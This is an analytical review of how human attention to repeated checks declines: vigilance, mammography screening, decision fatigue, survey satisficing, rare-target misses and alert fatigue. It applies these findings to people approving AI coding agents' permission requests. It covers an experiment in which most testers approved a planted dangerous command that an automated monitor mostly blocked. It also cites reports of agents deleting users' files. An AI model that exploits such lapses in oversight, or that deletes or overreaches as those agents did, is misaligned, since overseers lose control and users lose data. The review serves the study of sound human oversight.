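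Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals as a vigilance task goes on. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argued that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. This fits with evidence that people rate vigilance tasks as demanding, and that detection falls fastest when events come quickly, signals are faint and the task loads memory. The rival view is that these tasks are so dull that attention wanders. Motivated people show less of a decline, which is hard to explain if they have run out of resources. Breaks usually help, but both views predict that. Both may be partly right, because people's minds may wander more once concentrating has become tiring.

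People's expectations also affect how well they perform during a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which novices searched images of baggage. They missed more targets as the session went on when only 2% of the bags contained one, but not when targets were common. Tiredness alone can't easily explain that difference. Someone who has seen 50 harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless, so they search it for less time and need stronger evidence to report a target. Short periods with many targets restored detection.

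Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of real work outside the laboratory. The wartime radar study reported a decline, but a later study of 16 radar operators did not. At an airport, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as screeners who worked for 20 minutes. There was little sign of a decline when their workload was low or moderate, but there was a decline when it was high. The fourth study, from Norway, was about mammograms.

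Control over the pace may explain much of the difference. Someone who watches an AI agent's actions scroll past, like a radar operator, can't go back to what they missed. An annotator with a queue of replies can slow down or look again. The laboratory findings are therefore a better guide to live monitoring than to labelling.

### The fall from 78% to 66%

AI research sometimes relies on medical studies for its account of human fatigue. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built FALCON, a system that divides cases between an AI classifier and a human expert who gets tired. They simulated the experts and checked the simulation against a curve from real breast screening, in which radiologists' "correct recall rate" fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings.

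In breast screening, recalling a woman means calling her back for further tests. *How much is enough?* (Scott and Gale) describes correct recall as a measure of sensitivity, which here means the share of cases needing recall that the reader did recall. It differs from the recall rate, which is the share of all screened women who are called back, usually a few per cent. If correct recall fell from 78% to 66%, readers went from missing 22% of the cases needing recall to missing 34%, about half as many again.

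The curve, which Zhang and colleagues credit to *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997), comes from radiologists reading test films from a British self-assessment scheme. Zhang and colleagues present it as real-world data, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers. About a third of the 120 test cases were malignant, whereas screening in England detects cancer in about eight women per thousand. Scott and Gale describe the scheme's cases as difficult and chosen so that readers could test themselves.

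Cowley and Gale reported that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes. According to the 2014 review by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, their data showed a trend towards more misses and fewer false alarms, but the statistical test showed only that performance was not constant throughout. The study is reasonable evidence that performance changes during a long test, but weak evidence for a smooth 12-point drop and even weaker evidence of what happens in ordinary screening.

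The fall in false alarms matters because the correct recall rate does not count them. A reader who becomes reluctant to recall anyone will miss more cancers but also raise fewer false alarms, which is a different problem from losing the ability to tell women with cancer from healthy women.

### What happened in real screening

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had far better data, from 360 specialists who read the mammograms of about 1.07 million women at English screening centres. They counted how many women each specialist had assessed since their last break of at least 20 minutes, and tracked performance up to the 200th woman. Most specialists took more than two hours to read that many.

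The specialists recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session but 3.24% by the 200th reading. Their average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of women in whom they detected cancer did not change significantly, so the recalls they no longer made would mostly have been false alarms. In a national programme screening two million women a year, the same drop would mean 28,400 fewer recalls a year.

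"No significant change" still leaves room for a modest decline. For every five further readings, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Two hundred readings contain 40 such steps, and

0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92,

so the best estimate is a fall of about 8%. The interval runs from a fall of 21% to a rise of 3%. It does exclude a decline like the one in the FALCON paper. Going from 78% to 66% means finding 15% fewer of the cases that matter over 100 readings, and the English interval allows a fall of at most about 11% over that many.

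Easier cases late in the session can't explain the English results. In half of the data, the second specialist read each batch in the opposite order from the first, yet both recalled fewer women and worked faster as they went on. The data came from a trial testing whether reversing the order would catch more cancers. If two specialists both become less alert towards the end of a batch, they will miss cancers in the same women, but if one starts from the other end, each can catch cancers the other misses. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reports that reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.97 to 1.06). The batches had only about 35 cases, though, so the trial tested short sessions.

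Norwegian radiologists did seem to miss slightly more cases as a batch went on. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*. Their model predicted that sensitivity would fall slowly during a batch, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, would rise.

Two standard measures can separate a loss of ability from a change in caution:

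d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the reader is better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. A higher c means that the reader needs stronger evidence before recalling a woman. The Norwegian predictions give these values:

| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
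|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 95.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

The specialists' ability barely changed, but they became more reluctant to recall women. This fits the idea that people expect fewer cancers after a long run of healthy women. Saving effort may also have contributed, since the median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in correctly detected cancers.

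Leaving out cancers that both readers missed inflates the Norwegian sensitivity figures. The order of the cases also wasn't fully random. During delays, some centres apparently had suspicious mammograms read first, which would make early performance look better than it was. The model excluded the first three readings in each batch, but that may not have removed all of this bias.

Greater caution among annotators about flagging AI outputs would save time if most flags were false, but it would be dangerous if the checks were meant to catch rare harmful outputs.

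Some laboratory results are much worse. The 2014 review by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues re-analysed six studies that used test sets. Sensitivity fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans, but rose by 15 points in the shortest sessions, which had only 27 mammograms. The CT experiment displayed the scans at a fixed scrolling speed, so readers couldn't take longer when they needed to. None of the original experiments was designed to measure decline, but the larger fall in the CT experiment again suggests that people cope better when they control the pace.

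### Shortcuts in long surveys

Survey researchers have studied a different kind of decline. *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (Krosnick, 1991) applied the idea of satisficing to questionnaires. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, search their memory, form a judgement and match it to one of the options. Someone who satisfices does these steps carelessly or skips some. They might pick the first acceptable option, agree with every statement, or give a whole column of items the same rating.

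Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when questions are difficult and when people have less ability or motivation. A long survey can reduce motivation without tiring anyone much. The answers that satisficing produces may also look normal, because "agree" is a sensible answer to many questions. Similarly, a project that checks only whether answers are plausible may miss an annotator who always picks the longer of two replies.

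In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues tested how soon answers get worse. Online respondents made up to 30 choices between pairs of imaginary profiles, such as two political candidates who differed in age, experience and policies. Satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough answer to save effort, increased detectably but not by much. The researchers concluded that similar surveys could include dozens of choices without a substantial loss of quality.

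These choices are comparison queries, so the result is relevant to people who compare AI outputs. The experiment also randomized what each profile contained, which avoids the common problem of late choices being harder on average than early ones. However, a profile is a short table that people can read in seconds. Several people in *From Feelings to Metrics* said they skimmed long AI answers even with only 12 pairs to compare, though their comments don't show whether they skimmed more as they went on. It probably makes more sense to limit the amount of reading than the number of comparisons.

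### Judges, nurses and decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is tiring in itself and makes later decisions worse. The best-known evidence comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who studied 1,112 rulings on requests from Israeli prisoners, mostly for parole. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate rose sharply again after a meal break. The researchers suggested that tired judges refused parole because it was easier to keep things as they were.

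The order of the cases may also explain the fall. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) reported that prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and that they were less likely to get parole at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce part of it. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the cases they hear then will mostly be refusals, even if nobody is tired. These objections make it hard to believe that tiredness caused a fall from 65% to nearly zero, though they don't prove that it had no effect on the judges.

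The theory behind decision fatigue has also held up poorly when tested again. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* explains that decision fatigue grew out of the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. Experiments on this idea, known as ego depletion, usually have people do one task that requires self-control and then test whether they do worse on another. Hagger and colleagues (2016) repeated such an experiment in 23 laboratories with about 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Vohs and colleagues (2021) ran a similar project in 36 laboratories and also found almost no effect. The tasks in these experiments were short, so the results are better evidence about the theory than about eight hours of difficult work.

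Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, examined real work more carefully, using data on 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. They expected tired nurses to give higher ratings, which are safer, and to rely more on the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint. They registered these predictions and their methods before seeing the data, so they couldn't look for a pattern afterwards.

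The study's best comparison used the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in an essentially random order. Their urgency ratings were almost the same, differing by 0.05 standard deviations. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, also found no sign of decision fatigue. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

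A simpler analysis by time of day would have shown an effect. The nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning, 19.3% at about six in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this reflects who calls at different hours and which clinics are open. Many studies that seem to support decision fatigue also compare decisions by time of day. For instance, *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids late in the day, but the patients they see then may also be different.

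The Swedish study tested whether the nurses' ratings shifted in the expected directions, but it had no record of whether the ratings were correct. A tired nurse might rate more callers too high and more too low without changing the average. The nurses also had software that guided them through the symptoms, which may have protected them from lapses.

Some evidence suggests that answers do get worse. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Accuracy is a better measure of answer quality than a shift in ratings, but analysts may issue many forecasts on days when the news is unusually hard to interpret, which could also make their forecasts less accurate.

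The evidence is stronger for very long shifts. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study of trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. In another study, 12 radiologists read bone X-rays less accurately after a night shift than during a normal day (0.81 against 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Lack of sleep probably explains much of the second result.

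People make more mistakes after ten hours of work or a night without sleep. But there is little good evidence that a few hours of ordinary decisions push people towards the default answer, and the dramatic figures from the parole study are a poor basis for deciding how many questions a supervisor can handle. Many annotators also have less training and less at stake than radiologists, nurses and judges, so they may start to save effort sooner.

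### How a study can create or hide a decline

Answers can get worse during a session because the harder items come later, even if people aren't tired. In one of the six studies in the 2014 review, readers looked for broken bones in 30 easier X-rays and then in 30 harder ones. They were completely confident about 70% of the fractures among the first 25 cases, but only 38% of those among the last ten. After Taylor-Phillips and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty, the estimated fall in sensitivity was one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

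An AI system that chooses its own questions can cause the same problem. As it learns, it becomes unsure about different items, which may be harder or easier for people. Comparing an annotator's first hundred labels with the last hundred would then mix the effect of the session with the effect of the selection. Putting golden questions of equal difficulty at random points in the session avoids this. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, a project would need about 1,770 golden answers from early in sessions and as many from late in sessions. If one question in 20 is golden, that means roughly 70,000 labels in total.

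A group's average accuracy can hide a decline if less accurate people leave early. Suppose 50 careful annotators start at 95% accuracy and 50 careless ones at 75%, so the group averages 85%. The careless ones quit after an hour. If the careful annotators then slip to 91%, the group's average still rises by six points, even though everyone who stayed got worse. Following the same individuals through the session avoids this problem. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues considered a similar possibility, because specialists who chose long sessions might have been faster and recalled fewer women. The pattern remained when they repeated the analysis using only sessions of at least a given length.

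Practice can hide a decline too. If an annotator gains four points of accuracy by learning the instructions and loses four through tiredness, her measured accuracy stays the same. A second session the next day can help separate the two effects, because she should have recovered from the tiredness but kept most of what she learned. People who already know the work may also have a shorter warm-up period. Specialists in the English screening programme had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so they had little left to learn about the basic task. They were still slowest and recalled the most women at the start of the day, and after a break both measures moved partway back to those levels. Researchers who compare the first ten answers with the next ten could mistake this warm-up for learning, and those who start counting only after the warm-up could miss it altogether.

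## Do people stop checking requests they usually approve?

People can approve a permission request without checking it even when they aren't tired. Most requests are harmless and look alike, so approving them becomes a habit, and people easily miss a dangerous request because they don't expect it. Tiredness can make this worse, but in the main experiment on AI agents' commands, most people failed to stop a dangerous command even early in a session.

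### Repetition and rarity

Habituation means responding less to something because it keeps happening. A person who moves next to a railway soon stops noticing the trains, and a person who sees the same approval box 80 times a day may stop reading it. They would still notice a fire alarm, so tiredness alone doesn't explain the change.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there (0.03% of the time). Each image stayed on the screen until they answered, so they could have searched for longer, unlike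 a radar operator watching for a brief signal.

Habituation makes people pay less attention to requests that look alike, and the low-prevalence effect makes them more likely to miss a bad request when bad ones are rare. Permission requests tend to cause both problems, because they appear in the same dialog box and nearly all of them are safe.

Missing more of the rare targets can even be the way to make the fewest mistakes. Suppose half of an agent's requests are dangerous, and a reviewer can tell them from safe ones with a d′ of 3. The best threshold for refusing a request then lies midway between the two kinds, and the reviewer approves 6.7% of the dangerous requests and refuses 6.7% of the safe ones. If only a share p of the requests is dangerous, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is higher by

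ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′,

which is 1.53 standard deviations when p is 1%. These are the results for 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous:

| Threshold | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests refused | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| Raised by 1.53 | 51 | 12 | 63 |

The raised threshold cuts mistakes by about 90%, but it lets through half of the dangerous requests. Raising it makes sense only if approving a dangerous request is no worse than refusing a safe one. If approving a dangerous request is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is midway again.

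People seem to need more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large increase in this threshold (a standardised difference of 1.80), but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items (0.13). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

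The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Supervisors rarely get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the shift was reversed, and they counted more borderline items as members of the rare category. A supervisor deciding what counts as "risky" might therefore become stricter as real risks get rarer.

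Some evidence also comes from real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during normal screening, where cancer is rare. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

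Each kind of danger can also be much rarer than danger overall. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A supervisor who has learned to stop commands that delete files may similarly overlook the first command that publishes a password.

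Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people could catch many of their own mistakes if they were able to correct their last answer. Someone who approves a deletion by mistake may also realise it a second later, but by then the agent may have deleted the file.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

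Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the main experiment on permission requests. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Through a research firm, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

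Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

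Testers refused six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, so they caught very little that it had missed.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That is a steep fall, but testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it. On this estimate, the decline during the session accounts for only 36 of the 910 approvals, or about 4%. Even after 50 requests, when testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, the decline accounts for about 12 of those 95 percentage points.

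The decline could have happened because testers grew tired, got used to the requests, or concluded that nothing bad was going to happen. None of these reasons explains the early approvals. Some testers may already have had the habit of approving, because people click through similar boxes in other software every day. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that it couldn't do any harm in a test environment.

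Rarity probably can't explain the early approvals by itself. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed only 30% of the rarest tools, even though they had to find them in a cluttered picture. But those people knew they were looking for a tool. Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, so many of them may not have been looking for danger.

### How far to trust the decline

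Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command. This matters because testers who reached 50 requests may have been different from those who didn't. Suppose half of the testers are careful and refuse 31% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and refuse 3%, however many requests they have seen. Together they refuse 17%. If the hasty testers get through more requests and make up 93% of those who reach 50, the refusal rate at that point is 5%, even though no tester has become less careful. This is an extreme case, but a milder version could exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers the early and late figures are based on, so it is hard to judge how precise those figures are.

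Developers working on their own projects might refuse more often than the testers did, because they have something to lose. But the testers knew someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the results while making the automated check the default for many of its customers, so the company had an interest in showing that people do badly. An independent team should repeat the experiment and place the dangerous command at a random position.

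It would also help to know how often the testers refused harmless requests. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests overall. If testers rejected harmless requests at a similar rate, those who refused only 5% of dangerous commands late in a session were barely distinguishing dangerous from harmless. That would be worse than the low-prevalence effect, in which people become less willing to report a target but can still tell targets from non-targets.

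People did better in a shorter experiment where bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who were asked to approve every action let through about 40% of those that went too far, while people in Anthropic's experiment let through 86% of the dangerous commands.

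That contrast fits the low-prevalence effect, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Yan's participants had just judged examples of each main kind of action, so they had some idea of what to look for. They were also deciding whether an action matched a request, which may be easier than working out what a line of code does.

### Why do people reject so many more plans?

Users approved 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post from Anthropic, reports 93%. Such high approval rates are weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of them.

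Approving without reading can be a reasonable choice. Someone who gets 100 requests a day and reads each for ten seconds will spend about 17 minutes a day on them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, they will see one about every ten days, after nearly three hours of reading. That isn't worth it if a bad command would only take an hour to fix by restoring a file from a backup, but it clearly is if the command could wipe a company's customer records. However, they may not know which kind of command they are approving until they read it.

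Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. One likely reason is that they read plans more closely. A plan describes the work as a whole and often arrives soon after the person gives the task, when they are still thinking about it. A permission request may arrive 20 minutes later, when they are in the middle of something else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)*, a survey of permission systems, found that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information. Most approval prompts in products show only a raw command on a single line.

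Plans may also need changing more often than commands. A plan to redesign a web page contains dozens of choices that a person might want to make differently, while a command that lists the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsuitable, people who read both with equal care would produce the same figures. Some users may also reject a suitable plan because they have thought of a better one.

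An experiment could separate these explanations by putting the same mistake in a plan for some people and in a command for others. If people caught it more often in the plan, the need for changes couldn't explain the difference. The experiment still wouldn't show whether they read the plan more carefully or just found it easier to understand.

### Commands that are hard to judge

Careful reading doesn't help much if a person can't tell what a command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, using 290 public reports about AI agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as deleting someone's documents. The others described flaws or demonstrated how harm could happen. Most reports came from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults.

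The way users reviewed the agent's actions was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. At least six reports involved both.

In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex agent to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for the old and new words. The user only needed to know that one word in one file would change. Short commands can be just as hard to understand. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

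Automatic approval is a different problem from inattention, because someone who has turned off the requests can't overlook one. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts push people into turning them off. That is plausible when a session can produce hundreds of requests, but the reports can't show how often it happens. Some people probably turn the requests off on the first day because they want the agent to work faster. (People can also let an agent skip the question for certain commands only.)

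The reports don't show how risky automatic approval is either, because nobody knows how many sessions with it went well. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a session without problems. They may also be more willing to blame the agent than to admit they approved a command without reading it, so the analysis could undercount careless approvals. User review was not the most common factor. Mistakes by the AI model were a factor in 168 reports, and failures in the software meant to restrain it were a factor in 218.

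### Habit, fatigue or hurry

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. People could choose more than one answer:

| How people said they handle requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
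| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

About a third of them (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. In the interviews, one person described seeing many similar requests and said, "after that, I stopped caring." Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something, and a third person found it exhausting to read and approve each one. The reasons seem to be habit, hurry and fatigue, but each leads to the same approval. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to assume that someone who keeps approving a kind of action wants the agent to do it without asking.

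Trust can also reduce checking. In the survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable. That may be sensible if the next task is similar, but less so if the agent moves from fixing spelling mistakes to changing a database.

Many people said they save their attention for the requests that matter. About three-quarters (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Skimming the rest would do little harm if they always managed this, but a person has to read a request at least briefly to notice that it is unusual, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command that should have stood out.

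People may also overestimate how carefully they read. Nearly half of the survey's respondents said they read requests carefully, yet fewer than one in seven testers refused the dangerous command. The two groups were different people facing different stakes, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone's answer was wrong. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

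Behavioral records avoid the problem of self-report, but they don't show why behavior changed. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

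Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than earned trust, because people who trusted the agents more would still inspect the code closely. The drop in comments only weakly supports that view, because reviewers also write less when they find fewer faults. The code may have improved, since the agents received updates during the study and the researchers did not measure its quality directly.

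### Alerts in medicine

Doctors have faced frequent computer warnings for much longer than programmers have. Medical software may warn that two drugs interact badly or remind a doctor that a patient is due for a vaccine, and the doctor can accept or dismiss the advice. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. People often blame this on "alert fatigue", a term as vague as "approval fatigue".

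Ancker and colleagues tested two possible explanations for why clinicians miss or ignore alerts. One is that clinicians have too much information to pick out the useful alerts. The other is that they gradually stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

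Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept the alerts, so the amount of work alone didn't seem to matter. But with each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was about 30% lower. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already received the same one for the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was also about 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. But dismissing a repeat can be a considered decision. If a patient refused a vaccine in March, the doctor has little reason to act on the same reminder in April. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% when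 they had accepted it the first time.

Ancker and colleagues found no general sign that new reminders lost their effect over time. Of the six they could track, only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak in acceptance and then a fall. The fall probably happened because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians typically received over 4,000 a year. They may have become habituated to reminders in general before the new ones appeared, just as Anthropic's testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve".

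In an earlier study, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation could explain the decline, but clinicians may also have responded first to alerts about the patients who were easiest to recruit.

People may dismiss a smaller share of alerts after a change without reading any of them more carefully. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists dismissed 93% of drug alerts before a hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The removal alone could explain this drop. If the pharmacists had dismissed 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always dismissed, they would now dismiss 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%.

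Hospital staff also say that timing matters. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff typically dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's record. One explained that they had opened the record with a specific goal in mind, and the alert was about something else. A programmer whose agent interrupts a difficult bug fix may approve its request without checking it for much the same reason.

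The medical evidence suggests that reducing a person's total workload may not make them check alerts more carefully if they still get many repetitive alerts. It is less useful for estimating how often people make mistakes. Ancker and colleagues had no record of which dismissals were wrong, and clinicians with many alerts per visit may have had patients whose problems made the standard advice less suitable. Carelessness also has different results in the two settings, because a doctor who dismisses an alert unread goes ahead with a treatment they chose themselves, while a programmer who approves a request unread may let the agent do something that no person has considered.

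## What happens over weeks and months of questions?

When questions continue for weeks or months, people who can ignore them tend to answer fewer, and people who can leave often do. Those who stay can remain accurate for months, though their answers may become quicker and more alike. Programmers supervising a coding agent can also turn off its permission requests. Experienced users do this more often than new ones, which could reflect fatigue, justified trust, or both.

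### Five months of rewards and punishments

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent of the same name that learned from people in LambdaMOO between May and October 2000. LambdaMOO is a text-based online world where people chat in shared rooms and act by typing verbs such as "hug". Every few minutes, Cobot did one of nine things, such as raising a topic, introducing two people, starting a word game or staying silent. Anyone present could reward or punish it, which changed how likely it was to repeat the action around that person.

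Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, or about one for every 20 actions. Of the 254 people who gave any feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. Isbell and colleagues had expected something like this. To keep the people who gave the most feedback from deciding how Cobot behaved towards everyone, they had it learn each person's preferences separately and combine those of whoever was in the room.

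Feedback per action fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people's tastes changed as the novelty wore off, and that satisfied people saw no need to keep rewarding behaviour they liked. Their evidence for the second explanation comes from two of the most dedicated trainers. Cobot had clearly learned what both of them wanted (for one of them, it chose a word game 99% of the time), and both gave less feedback as the months passed.

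However, a bored trainer would also have stopped responding. Satisfaction is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because Cobot learned almost nothing about most people's preferences and still chose its actions nearly at random around them.

One way to investigate why people start giving less feedback is to make the agent perform worse. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which Knox and colleagues lowered the quality of an agent's behaviour whenever people gave less feedback. People then gave more, although the agent performed less well. Some of them had evidently cut back because they saw nothing to correct, not because they were too tired.

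Cobot never asked anyone directly about its behaviour, and nobody had to respond. What happened over the five months is good evidence that voluntary feedback can decline and come mostly from a few people, but weaker evidence about what happens when a system asks a question and waits for an answer.

### Phones that ask several times a day

Psychologists have much more data on direct questions, from a method called experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to report what they are doing and how they feel. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students both a questionnaire length (up to 30 or up to 60 items) and a frequency (three, six or nine times a day) for 14 days. The lightest schedule came to at most 1,260 items and the heaviest to 7,560.

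The length of the questionnaire affected students more than the number they received each day. Students with the longer version found it more burdensome, by 0.62 of a point on a seven-point scale, and said they paid slightly less attention (0.24 of a point). They also completed fewer questionnaires. For a woman who received three a day, the estimated completion rate was 84% with the long version and 89% with the short one. The number of questionnaires per day had no clear overall effect on burden, compliance or reported attention.

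A few questionnaires also included an item that told students which answer to choose. Students got this item wrong only 19 times out of 528, too rarely to show whether the length or frequency of the questionnaires made a difference. The heaviest schedule may still have been too much for some students. Both students who dropped out during the two weeks had this schedule, as did two of the four who got the item wrong more than once.

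Compliance fell over time in all the groups. For a woman given three short questionnaires a day, the estimated rate was 91% on the first day and 84% on the fourteenth. If the same trend continued for eight weeks, compliance would fall to about 40%, but it might well level off before then. Average burden didn't rise during the study. In interviews, some students said they had got used to the prompts and others said the questions had become boring, so burden may have fallen for some and risen for others.

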